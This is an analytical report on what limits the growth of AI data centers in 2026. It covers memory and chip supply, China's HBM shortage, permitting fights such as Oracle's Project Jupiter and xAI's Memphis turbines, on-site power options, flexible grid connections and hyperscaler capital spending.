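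In late 2026, memory probably limits the industry more than power does. Power can still be the tighter limit for an individual company, and CSIS reported that some hyperscalers had more chips than they could run. But a company that can't get power in Northern Virginia may be able to send its chips to Texas or abroad, while moving a project doesn't increase the supply of memory.

Which limit is tightest could change over time. SK Hynix's chief financial officer expects the power capacity that large cloud companies have secured to more than double in 2027, while their capital spending grows by over 60 percent. If he is right, power will not be the tighter limit that year, though he has an obvious interest in this forecast. New memory fabs should be open by the early 2030s, when the supply of gas turbines could begin to limit growth.

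### Checking the 2024 forecast

Epoch AI's 2024 study concluded that training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year through 2030. It projected that power would limit growth first, followed by chip manufacturing. Two years later, newer estimates are available for several of its assumptions.

| Forecast or assumption in 2024 | Later estimate |
|---|---|
| 33,000–35,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
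| CoWoS growth of 60% a year through 2026, from TSMC's plans | 87% in 2025, 43% projected for 2026 |
| Growth in advanced wafers of 5–20% a year | About 53% in 2025 |
| About 30 GW of US AI capacity by 2030 | More than 50 GW, in EPRI's projection |

The study's supply forecasts were too low in nearly every case, and the wafer forecast was the furthest off. The study relied partly on TSMC's growth in years when nobody was ordering on this scale. The 53 percent figure comes from dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price per wafer, so it is too high if prices rose. But even if the 2025 count were 10 percent too high, growth would still have been about 38 percent.

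It also calculated that world production would need to reach about 100 million H100 equivalents by 2030 to keep training compute on trend. Epoch AI now projects that Nvidia alone could produce nearly that many in 2028. That projection depends on memory makers expanding as planned, which is harder than announcing new fabs because they must also install working equipment.

The study's prediction that power would be the first constraint looks wrong for 2026, but it was about 2030 and could still prove right. A later Epoch AI forecast, *AI in 2030*, lists shortages of chips or energy together among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

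### China has power but few advanced chips

China can add power plants much faster than the United States, so it is close to a natural experiment in which electricity is plentiful and chips are scarce. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, runs a large data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that the site had 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power in August 2026. The world's largest AI data center had about 80,000 two years earlier, in August 2024. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 in early 2028.

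Horinger uses about 2,100 watts of IT power per H100 equivalent, while an actual H100 needs 1,700 watts even with its share of cooling included. Cheap, abundant power lets Huawei tolerate less efficient chips, but it can't make up for having so few of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output.

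Memory is the main limit on China's supply of AI chips. US export controls stopped most sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's accelerators this year will contain Chinese HBM, and half of all its accelerators will use slower memory instead. The controls also keep China from buying the machines that print the most advanced chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that many of the dies from SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors, don't work.

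Investment is expanding China's HBM supply too. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 by the end of 2028. But with Chinese memory alone, Huawei could still produce only about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's projected output. Smuggling in another ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied would cost more than $40 billion and raise that share to only about 11 percent, because Huawei's chips would provide much less computing power per gigabyte of memory than Nvidia's.

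China's position is evidence that chips can limit AI even where power does not, but it is weaker evidence about the limits facing American companies, because they can pay TSMC and SK Hynix to expand. Huawei has to wait for Chinese suppliers to master processes that TSMC and SK Hynix already use. On Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, still fewer than Nvidia is expected to sell in 2026.

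## Do permits and local opposition stop data centers or only delay them?

A company with chips, turbines and money still needs permission to build. In the United States, opponents have stopped many early proposals, but projects that already had land, equipment and a customer have usually gone ahead, sometimes much later than planned. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico is an extreme case. In November 2026 it had buildings but no power, because its developers still lacked an air permit and a gas pipeline.

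### Who has to approve a large site

No single agency approves a data center. The times below are typical ones or legal targets, and a lawsuit can lengthen any of them.

| Approval | Who usually grants it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | A few months to more than a year |
| Air permit, smaller source | State environmental agency | 90 days in New Mexico, without a hearing |
| Air permit, major source | State agency, under federal rules | Up to a year from a complete application |
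| Water supply | Local utility or state water agency | Varies widely |
| Interstate gas pipeline | FERC | About two months if nobody objects, often a year or more otherwise |
| Route across public land | State land office or federal Bureau of Land Management | Months, with no fixed limit |
| High-voltage line | State utility commission | Often more than a decade, including construction |

A data center that takes all its power from the grid needs an air permit mainly for backup diesel generators, which rarely run. One that generates its own power by burning gas on site emits nitrogen oxides, a cause of smog, around the clock. Under the Clean Air Act, a turbine plant generally counts as a major source if it could emit 250 tons of a pollutant like this a year. Its developer then has to model the effect on local air and install the best available controls. Developers can avoid these requirements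 by accepting a legal cap on emissions just below the threshold, or by treating one large plant as two smaller ones.

Some companies have installed equipment before getting a permit, as xAI did in Memphis. S&P Global reports that Georgia regulators ordered the power company VoltaGrid to stop work beside a data center after activists sent them aerial photographs of unpermitted gas generators.

A large gas plant may also need a new pipeline. Developers can move a data center to a friendlier county, but a pipeline, like a railway, needs a continuous route, so one landowner can delay it.

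### Project Jupiter

Jupiter is a 2.5 GW campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in Doña Ana County, on the Mexican border. Its original power plan called for two gas plants, East and West. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, traces what happened next through state and federal filings.

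The New Mexico Environment Department received separate applications for the two plants in November 2025. They proposed caps on nitrogen oxides of 248.90 tons a year for East and 249.97 for West, each just under the 250-ton threshold but together almost 500 tons. In December the department replied that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and that it could not enforce caps so close to the threshold. The developer also had not secured all its turbines. The West application listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase".

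The department accepted the applications as complete in January 2026 and aimed to decide by April 22. After receiving more than 7,000 public comments, it ordered a hearing and moved its target date for a decision to July 21, according to News From The States. Oracle withdrew both applications on April 27. Oracle (2026) announced it would instead install up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which turn gas into electricity chemically, without burning it. The new application listed nitrogen oxide emissions of about 37 tons a year.

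Fuel cells still need gas. FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) describes the planned Green Chile pipeline, which would be 17.8 miles long and able to deliver 400,000 dekatherms a day. That gas would supply about 4.9 GW. If the fuel cells convert half of it to electricity, they will produce about the planned 2.45 GW, so the campus cannot run at full size without the pipeline.

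The pipeline company, Transwestern, had promised gas by August 15, 2026. In January it applied through a fast procedure that lets an established company build a small project if nobody protests within 60 days. FERC's staff protested on April 13 because Transwestern had not supplied a finding from the state's historic preservation office that the pipeline would not harm historic sites. Transwestern missed the May 13 deadline to supply it, and FERC began a full review.

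In March, the New Mexico State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. FERC asked for a route that avoided it, and Transwestern replied that no workable one existed. In July the Land Office refused again, citing water use, carbon emissions and the small revenue the state would receive (Oladimeji, 2026, *New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center*). The refusal may not stop the pipeline, because a FERC certificate lets a pipeline company take land that owners refuse to sell, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that this power extends to state-owned land.

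The fuel cells' air permit was also delayed. Searchlight New Mexico reported that the state supreme court paused the case in August after the group New Energy Economy complained of a rushed "trial by ambush". The court let the case resume in September. In October the press published emails in which state staff noted that newer modeling had doubled some pollution estimates. Oracle then proposed a design that would lower permitted emissions by 35 percent. By early November the developers, who had been accusing opponents of stalling, joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing, as Gentin reported in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026).

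The first public schedule had the campus operating by the end of 2026. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver to its customer in the first half of 2027, and in July it said the project was still on schedule. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect first power in 2029. Oracle's date looks unlikely with so much unresolved, but power could come before 2029. Transwestern originally planned to deliver the first gas four months after the protest period ended, so if FERC approved the pipeline in early 2027 and the company could get onto the land, gas might arrive that year.

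### Bills, water, noise and air

Of the local complaints, higher electricity bills affect the most people, because customers who live nowhere near a data center also pay more when demand outruns supply. PJM's capacity price has risen elevenfold since the auction for 2024. For a household that adds 2 kilowatts to peak demand, that is about $18 more a month if its supplier passes on the full cost. The closure of old power plants has also contributed to the rise. Fortune (2026) cites estimates that data centers could raise wholesale power costs by 6 to 29 percent. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover wires and other costs, but residents fear paying for new wires as well.

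Developers reply that they can cover their own costs. Oracle says it will pay all of Jupiter's energy costs and that on-site power will keep the campus from affecting local rates. Where the grid has spare capacity, a large customer can even lower other people's bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, has told regulators to make data centers pay for all their electric infrastructure, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. Such rules can settle who pays for a substation or a power line, but they do less about a regional shortage of power plants, which raises the price for everyone.

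Water is a serious concern in a desert, and many data centers evaporate it for cooling. Oracle says Jupiter will use a closed loop that needs little water from day to day.

Complaints about noise and air pollution have changed what companies build. In Vineland, New Jersey, the developer DataOne dropped a plan for 32 gas engines after a public outcry over emissions and chose fuel cells instead, according to WHYY's *Vineland data center makes case for on-site power generation during 6-hour hearing*. A Bloom executive said at the hearing that the technology was quieter than a hair dryer, but that comparison is weaker evidence about the noise from a whole site than from one unit.

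Fuel cells do little to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. D'Ammassa (2026) reports in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* that Jupiter's application projected 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice Albuquerque's emissions. Oracle promises in *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* to cut more than 3 million tons from the permitted total. But the pipeline could carry only enough gas to produce about 8.5 million tons, so roughly half of that cut appears to come from emissions the site could never have produced.

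Developers also offer jobs and tax revenue. Oracle expects Jupiter to create 4,000 construction jobs and support 1,500 permanent ones. The county that hosts a site benefits most, while higher power prices and carbon emissions affect people far beyond it.

### How far the opposition has spread

About seven in ten Americans oppose a data center near their home, according to a poll reported in Fortune. Several governments have considered or imposed a moratorium, a temporary ban on new projects. The main cases of 2026 differ greatly in how much they could affect.

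| Place | Month | Measure | What it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | April | Statewide ban, which the governor vetoed | Less than 5 MW of planned capacity |
| Hill County, Texas | May | One-year ban in unincorporated areas | Up to eight proposed sites |
| New York | July | Pause in state permits for sites of 50 MW or more | Nearly 12 GW of grid requests |
| Texas | August | Pause in grid approvals during an audit | 250 to 300 projects, mostly data centers |
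| Loudoun County, Virginia | September | Pause in new applications | Part of the world's largest data center market |

New York enacted the first statewide moratorium on data centers. The governor's office said it would last up to a year, but the order sets no such limit, according to the law firm Jones Day in *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). New York has few large data centers, and many of its 12 GW of requests are probably speculative.

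Texas matters far more. Its audit covers projects already in the grid connection process, and ERCOT expected to finish it in December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. A second Jones Day note, *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026), reports that at least 15 states have considered moratoria or similar restrictions.

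Developers can challenge local decisions in court. The township of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data center, but the developer sued, the township settled, and construction began within weeks of the vote. Hill County's ban may also be vulnerable to a lawsuit, because Texas counties have little power over land use. Its commissioners passed the ban three to two, and their leader said he had no other way to help residents who were "literally begging", according to Lee (2026), in *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*.

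Counts of affected projects are rising quickly. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, found that opponents blocked or stalled at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. Its *Q1 2026* report counted at least 75, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The average value fell from about $3.3 billion to $1.7 billion, either because newer disputes involve smaller projects or because the tracker is finding more of the small ones. The totals include both projects delayed by a few months and projects that will never open.

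Cancellations are a stricter measure. Heatmap Pro, a research service, attributed 25 cancellations in 2025 to local opposition, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. Those 25 projects would have needed at least 4.7 GW of power. Fortune (2026) reports more than 20 cancellations in the first quarter of 2026.

### Have opponents stopped any funded projects?

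Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that opposition rarely stops a large, funded project. In their view, nearly all the canceled projects were only plans, with no equipment on order and no grid agreement. They note that when a company expects to lose a local vote, it often withdraws quietly and builds on another site it already controls.

Jupiter and Saline are consistent with this. But the argument is partly circular, because Knuhtsen and colleagues count having permits as one sign that a project is past its riskiest stage. A project that opponents stop by blocking its permits will therefore tend to look like an early-stage project, however much its developer has spent.

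The best counterexample is probably in Prince William County, Virginia, where Compass, a large and well-funded data center developer, withdrew from a vast planned campus. The county had approved the project in 2023, but a judge voided the approval in 2025. Compass had not started building, so the case does not disprove the claim, but it shows that neither money nor a favorable vote guarantees a site. A funded project that opponents permanently stopped after major construction had begun would clearly refute the claim, but no well-documented case fits.

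Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June that moratoria were overwhelmingly in places that hardly mattered to the industry. This was a reasonable claim when the main examples were Maine and four Indiana counties, but the pauses in Texas and Loudoun County have since made it outdated.

### After 2027

A data center can take more than four years from land purchase to opening, so proposals that fail in 2026 mostly reduce what could open between about 2028 and 2030. If opponents kept canceling 20 projects a quarter, at the average size in 2025, the country would lose about 15 GW of proposals a year. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie is tracking 134 GW of proposed US data centers, according to Jaffe (2026), so the loss would be about 11 percent a year. Developers could probably absorb that, because they propose far more than they build and can replace some of what they lose.

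Local opposition would be harder to absorb if cancellations kept rising as they did between 2024 and early 2026, or if the best locations closed to new projects. Few places offer land, gas and a strong grid together, and a company that has to leave Texas or Northern Virginia may wait longer for power elsewhere. Operators have so far tried to stay in Texas by committing to the governor's standards (Patel, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*, 2026). The state's legislature meets in January 2027 and could replace the temporary pause with permanent rules. If those rules mainly make data centers pay more, most funded projects can afford them. A lasting cap on new connections would be much more serious, because it would close the market where many developers go when they can't get power elsewhere.

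## Can data centers get power without waiting for the grid?

Waiting for the grid is slow, and the promised date can slip. SemiAnalysis describes utilities that promised to power a data center in 2027 and later delayed it to 2029 because they couldn't get transformers or high-voltage breakers sooner. A company can instead generate electricity on site, as Oracle plans to at Project Jupiter. It can also get a faster connection by agreeing to use less power when the grid is strained, or move the work to a place with more power. Most of these options cost more than ordinary grid power, so their appeal depends on how much an AI company will pay to avoid a delay.

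### Power is cheap next to chips

In December 2025 Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI published *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. As Ostrovsky restates the core argument, energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power too, even at a much higher price. If demand for power rises, supply should rise too.

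The claim about cost is easy to check. Epoch AI estimates that a US data center with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. The estimate assumes that the site runs at 71 percent of capacity on average, that cooling and losses add 14 percent, and that grid power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity bill is then

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million,

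or 7 percent of the total. Chips account for most of the rest. In a separate estimate, Epoch AI puts the cost of building 1 GW of server power at $44 billion, of which $30 billion is IT hardware. Epoch AI converts a purchase into a yearly cost by multiplying it by 0.24 for hardware, which wears out quickly, and by 0.13 for buildings. That makes $7.2 billion a year for hardware and $1.8 billion for everything else, slightly more than the first estimate's total.

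On-site power costs more than grid power. A gas plant for a 1 GW site with no grid connection typically costs about $5 billion, according to the SemiAnalysis report *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The figures in the table also include an assumed 5 cents per kilowatt-hour for fuel and maintenance. The last row is for a company that expects to need the plant only for the life of its first set of chips.

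| Source of power | Power ($ billion a year) | Total ($ billion a year) | Power's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.6 | 8.5 | 7% |
| On-site plant, paid off like a building | 1.0 | 8.9 | 11% |
| On-site plant, paid off like chips | 1.6 | 9.5 | 16% |

In the middle row, electricity costs about 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, 70 percent more than grid electricity, but the whole data center costs only 5 percent more.

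Whether that is worth paying depends on how much a data center earns by opening earlier, and estimates differ by a factor of ten. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, put the revenue of a company that rents out AI chips at $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that each quarter of delay costs a 1 GW site about $10 billion in revenue, or $40 billion a year, according to Xinhua. Holbrook and colleagues say that selling access to a leading model can bring in $100 billion per gigawatt a year. That can't be typical, because at that rate the world's 30 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025 would earn $3 trillion a year, many times the industry's actual revenue.

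The value of opening early also depends on profit rather than revenue. A company that rents out chips for $11 billion a year and spends $8.5 billion gains $2.5 billion by opening a year early, which is half the price of a $5 billion power plant. It would have to resell the plant afterward or keep using it to recover the rest. On Huang's figure, the same year is worth more than $30 billion, over six times the price of the plant. The gain is also larger for a company that already has its chips in a warehouse, since it has to pay for them whether they run or not.

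The largest AI companies can easily afford expensive power, but smaller developers often can't, because the $5 billion comes due before the site earns anything. Holbrook and colleagues describe a circular problem in which lenders want a signed customer, customers want a credible schedule, and developers can't offer one until they have paid deposits on the equipment.

### What a company can install on site

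The expectation that supply will follow demand is harder to test, because supply depends on what manufacturers can deliver. Pandey and colleagues compared the main gas-fired options at the end of 2025, when prices and waits were already rising. Their cost figures cover the installed plant.

| Option | Size of one unit | Cost per kW | Wait for delivery | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-derived turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
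| Small industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | Weeks |
| Piston engine | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | Weeks to 10 months |
| Fuel cell | 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | – | Weeks |

**Small turbines** were the first choice because trucks can carry them and ordinary crews can install them. But the same few foundries make the blades for both small and large turbines. Holbrook and colleagues found that by September 2026, turbines were sold out until after 2030. Buyers could get one sooner by taking over someone else's place on the production line. In one public case, the buyer paid 16 percent more than the factory price, or 46 percent more with all costs included. Some suppliers avoid the wait by rebuilding old aircraft engines. ProEnergy makes generators from the engine cores of Boeing 747s, but the number of retired jets limits how many can be built.

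**Piston engines** run much cooler than turbines, so they need little of the exotic metal that makes turbine blades scarce. This makes them the clearest case of supply responding to demand. INNIO expects to raise its annual capacity from 3.5 GW in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030, and Caterpillar plans to make nearly three times as many large engines as in 2024. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 on-site generator manufacturers with large data center orders, up from 12 a year earlier. But engines are so small that a 2 GW plant of 5 MW engines would need 400 of them plus spares, and Pandey and colleagues expect such a fleet to need almost 40 services a week.

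**Fuel cells** are cleaner and quick to install, but they cost about twice as much and their cell stacks last only five or six years. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders, said it could be producing 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Project Jupiter alone would need more than a year of production at that rate. The largest fuel cell plants running in late 2025 produced only tens of megawatts.

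**Steam plants**, which burn gas under a boiler, avoid the blade shortage because steam is much cooler than the gas in a modern turbine. They are less efficient, and they need boilermakers, and the United States has only about 10,200 of those. The threshold for counting as a major source of pollution is also lower for steam plants, at 100 tons a year instead of the 250 for simple gas turbines.

**Solar panels with batteries** need no fuel, pipeline or air permit for combustion, but they take up a lot of land. Because of nights and winters, 1 GW of steady demand takes 4 to 7 GW of panels, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's essay *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. The essay puts the land needed at about 20,000 acres, or perhaps 6,000 with panels packed closely on fixed mounts. The best working example is a very small one in Sparks, Nevada, where the developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood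 Materials have run a data center since June 2025 on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. Crusoe reported 99.2 percent availability over seven months, compared with an average of about 99.93 percent for the US grid.

**Nuclear power** is slower still. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, estimates that new reactors will take five to ten years. Reopening a closed reactor is quicker, but very few closed American reactors are intact enough to restart. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of one, at Three Mile Island. A data center can also buy power from a reactor that is already running, but that leaves less for everyone else on the grid.

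Any on-site plant also needs its own backup, because it lacks the thousands of generators that make a grid reliable. To supply 200 MW from 30 MW turbines, an owner might install nine, so that seven can run while one stands by and another is under repair. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, has 1.4 GW of IT power and a planned 2.3 GW of engines. Most of the difference covers cooling on the hottest days, and the rest is spare capacity.

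### xAI in Memphis

Elon Musk's xAI gave the industry its model for on-site power. In 2024 it turned a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center called Colossus. Ostrovsky reports that the company brought 140 MW online in 122 days. It rented 16 MW turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure and used 34 truck-mounted gas engines from the power company VoltaGrid instead of waiting for a full grid connection or new turbines.

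Running Colossus was harder than xAI expected. Thousands of chips training a model together start and stop calculating at the same moment, which made the site's power demand jump by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. These swings can wear out a turbine's shaft, so xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb them. Once the utility could supply the site, xAI moved to grid power and kept generators as backup.

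xAI's turbines stood near residential neighborhoods and reportedly lacked pollution controls. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. xAI had no air permit at the time, and its defenders said temporary turbines did not need one. That July, the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15. University of Tennessee researchers who analyzed the air for *TIME* found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived. The city commissioned tests that found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but the tests covered only two days and left out ozone.

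xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi. The data center is a few hundred meters north of the border, and an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site on the Mississippi side. Mississippi let trailer-mounted turbines run there for up to 12 months without an air permit. In March 2026 the state's permit board unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. Opponents are challenging Mississippi's earlier exemption in federal court. Federal rules exempt some portable piston engines from ordinary permits, but the Environmental Protection Agency confirmed in January 2026 that turbines of this size must meet federal emission standards.

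xAI's Memphis site shows that a company can power a large site within months, but xAI started with an existing building, found generators to rent and ran turbines before it had a permit. Few others could do the same at a larger scale. A gigawatt would take more than 60 turbines of the size xAI rented. Their manufacturer, Solar Turbines, made about 600 MW of turbines a year between 2020 and 2024.

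### How much on-site power is running

Holbrook and colleagues put the American total at about 3 GW of IT power, equal to three of the largest single sites. They say in one passage that this capacity is already running and in another that it is due by the end of 2026, so probably somewhat less was operating in September. They also count 75 GW of firm orders for on-site power equipment at AI data centers, about 20 GW of them placed in the second quarter of 2026.

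The 75 GW of generators on order would support only about 46 GW of IT power if every site needed as much extra capacity as Shackelford County. Holbrook and colleagues also report that some buyers have paid deposits on turbines without having a site for them, and that equipment from failed projects is already back on the market. SemiAnalysis sells this data and predicted the trend early, so it has some interest in a high count. Still, half of those orders would support more than seven times the capacity now running.

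Developers of on-site plants will face obstacles besides generator delivery. Engines and fuel cells need switchgear and transformers, which are scarce partly because data centers use them too. A piston-engine plant also competes with its data center for electricians, and SemiAnalysis expects the industry to be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Most on-site plants need a gas pipeline as well. In Texas, a developer can build a pipeline without federal approval of the route, which is one reason so many on-site projects are there.

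Forecasts of a power shortage often still show a gap after counting alternatives to the grid. Morgan Stanley expected US data centers to need 97 GW by 2028 and to fall 70 GW short, according to Xinhua. On-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear power would reduce the shortfall to 33 GW. That would leave 64 GW of data centers with power, while EPRI's projection, which covers only AI, implies demand of about 20 GW that year. Much of the gap therefore depends on how many of the planned sites are built.

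The longer-term case for a shortage is stronger. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, notes that if US AI capacity reached 50 GW in 2030 and kept growing at the same rate, it would need 500 GW by 2035. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, argues that AI companies would have to invest far more in energy now. They have the money to do so. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay estimates that paying the three largest turbine makers twice the normal price for 100 GW would cover 20 years of the makers' capital spending. But manufacturers need several years to turn that money into turbines, so supply will arrive in time only if buyers commit well before they need the power.

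### Connections that allow for interruptions

A flexible connection needs the least new equipment, because the grid operator doesn't have to build for the site's full demand at the grid's peak. When the operator orders a cut in power use, the data center's owner can pause training, shift work to another region, or run on batteries or generators until the cut ends.

In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much new demand the US grid could accept on these terms. They took several years of hourly demand in 22 regions, which cover 95 percent of the country's load, and treated each region's past seasonal peaks as the most it could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and reduced it by the excess whenever total demand went over the limit.

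Suppose a region's demand peaks at 100 GW and exceeds 90 GW in 44 hours a year, averaging 95 GW in those hours. To keep the total within that peak, a new 10 GW load would have to give up an average of 5 GW for 44 hours, or 220 gigawatt-hours. That is 0.25 percent of the 87,600 gigawatt-hours it would use running at full power all year.

If new customers accepted power cuts of 0.25 percent, the 22 regions could add 76 GW, about a tenth of national peak demand. Cuts of that size are equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, but most would be partial, and the average one would last 1.7 hours. If customers accepted cuts of 1 percent, the regions could add 126 GW, Utility Dive reported.

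Getting power this way would cost about $21 million a year (a quarter of a percent of $8.5 billion), compared with $5 billion for an on-site plant. But Ostrovsky points out that if it were easy, data centers would already be doing it.

One objection is that this approach could make the grid less reliable. A past peak is only a rough guide to what a grid can serve today, because old plants close and reserves can shrink. PJM's auctions have already left it short of its reserve target for 2028, so some of the spare capacity that Norris and colleagues found there may not exist. Some of the capacity the method finds in spring and fall may also be unavailable, because operators take plants offline for maintenance then. And if tens of gigawatts of data centers had to cut their use in the same heat wave, a software failure or a broken promise to cut back could cause a blackout.

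Transmission may be a bigger problem. The study assumes power can flow freely within each region, but a 1 GW data center connects at one place, where the local line may be full even when the region has plenty of power. According to Works in Progress, the United States has enough electricity, and its main difficulty is getting it to where data centers need it. The 76 GW is therefore best read as an upper estimate. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay calculates that even the full amount would cover growth only from 2026 to 2028 in optimistic scenarios for AI.

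Data centers have long promised their customers near-perfect service, so operators are reluctant to accept power cuts. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* argues, however, that AI work is much easier to pause than ordinary cloud computing. A training run, for example, can save its progress and resume later. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of 256 chips by 25 percent for three hours without unacceptable delays to the work. The trial was far smaller than a gigawatt site, but Microsoft has since built a large data center near Atlanta without backup generators or batteries for its AI chips, relying on a dependable local grid.

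Texas has begun to make flexibility a binding requirement for some data centers. By May 2026, regulators had approved two arrangements in which a data center takes power directly from an existing plant. If ERCOT orders it, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes so that the plant can send its full output to the grid. One arrangement pairs a 760 MW data center with a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. Rules are less settled elsewhere. Walsh, Farmer and colleagues (2026) recommend that states create a legal class for flexible large loads and offer faster connections to customers who commit to cutting their use.

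### Splitting the work, or sending it elsewhere

A developer that can't get enough power in one place could train a model at several. Each site would train a copy of the model on its own share of the data and regularly exchange updates with the others. The size of the updates is a bigger obstacle than the distance between sites, because light crosses 5,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about 25 milliseconds. For a model with 5 trillion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full update is 10 terabytes, which takes eight seconds to send at 10 terabits a second. That delay is tolerable if the sites exchange updates every few minutes, but far too long if they do so every second.

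In October 2025 Epoch AI published a design for a 10 GW training run split across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometers. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, so no single plant could supply the run. Epoch AI still expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers before they split a run this widely. The dozen sites would average more than 0.8 GW each, not far below the world's largest data center in November 2026. Splitting a run makes it easier to use spare power in scattered places but doesn't reduce the total power it needs.

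Building abroad helps a company reach power that is already available. OpenAI and its partners chose Abu Dhabi for a campus planned at up to 5 GW. But a new gas plant there needs turbines from the same manufacturers as one in Texas, and American export rules apply to the chips. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could also slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment, though it probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing.

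The most distant option is to put data centers in orbit, where solar panels can stay in almost constant sunlight. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 in November 2025. A gigawatt of chips would need more than a square kilometer of radiators, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. Google researchers estimated in 2025 that orbital computing could compete with the cost of energy on Earth if launch prices fell to about $200 per kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s.

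## How far can money and government priority speed up construction?

Money has shortened waits for individual AI companies more than for the industry as a whole, because the quickest way to get capacity is to buy what someone else has already built. New capacity depends on factories and trained workers, which take years to add however much buyers offer. Governments can shorten some waits that money can't, especially for permits and power lines. China has done so on a large scale, while US measures have so far done more to keep old power plants open than to add new ones.

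### How much companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI investment in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

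At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt, $730 billion would pay for about 17 GW of data centers. The actual capacity must be lower, because some of the money goes elsewhere. Amazon's cloud division, for example, accounted for only $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter.

Estimates of AI's share of US GDP differ because they count different things:

| Estimate | Share of GDP | What it counts |
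|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | AI-related investment in the United States |
| Epoch AI, first quarter of 2026 | 1.4–1.5% | All computing infrastructure in the United States |
| Carnegie, full year 2026 | About 2% | Worldwide investment by the largest US technology companies |

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI spending at 1.4 percent of US GDP, up from 0.7 percent, but that figure appears to include the ordinary computers that companies were already buying before the boom. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts AI-related investment at about 0.8 percent and the total, including ordinary computers, at about 1.5 percent.

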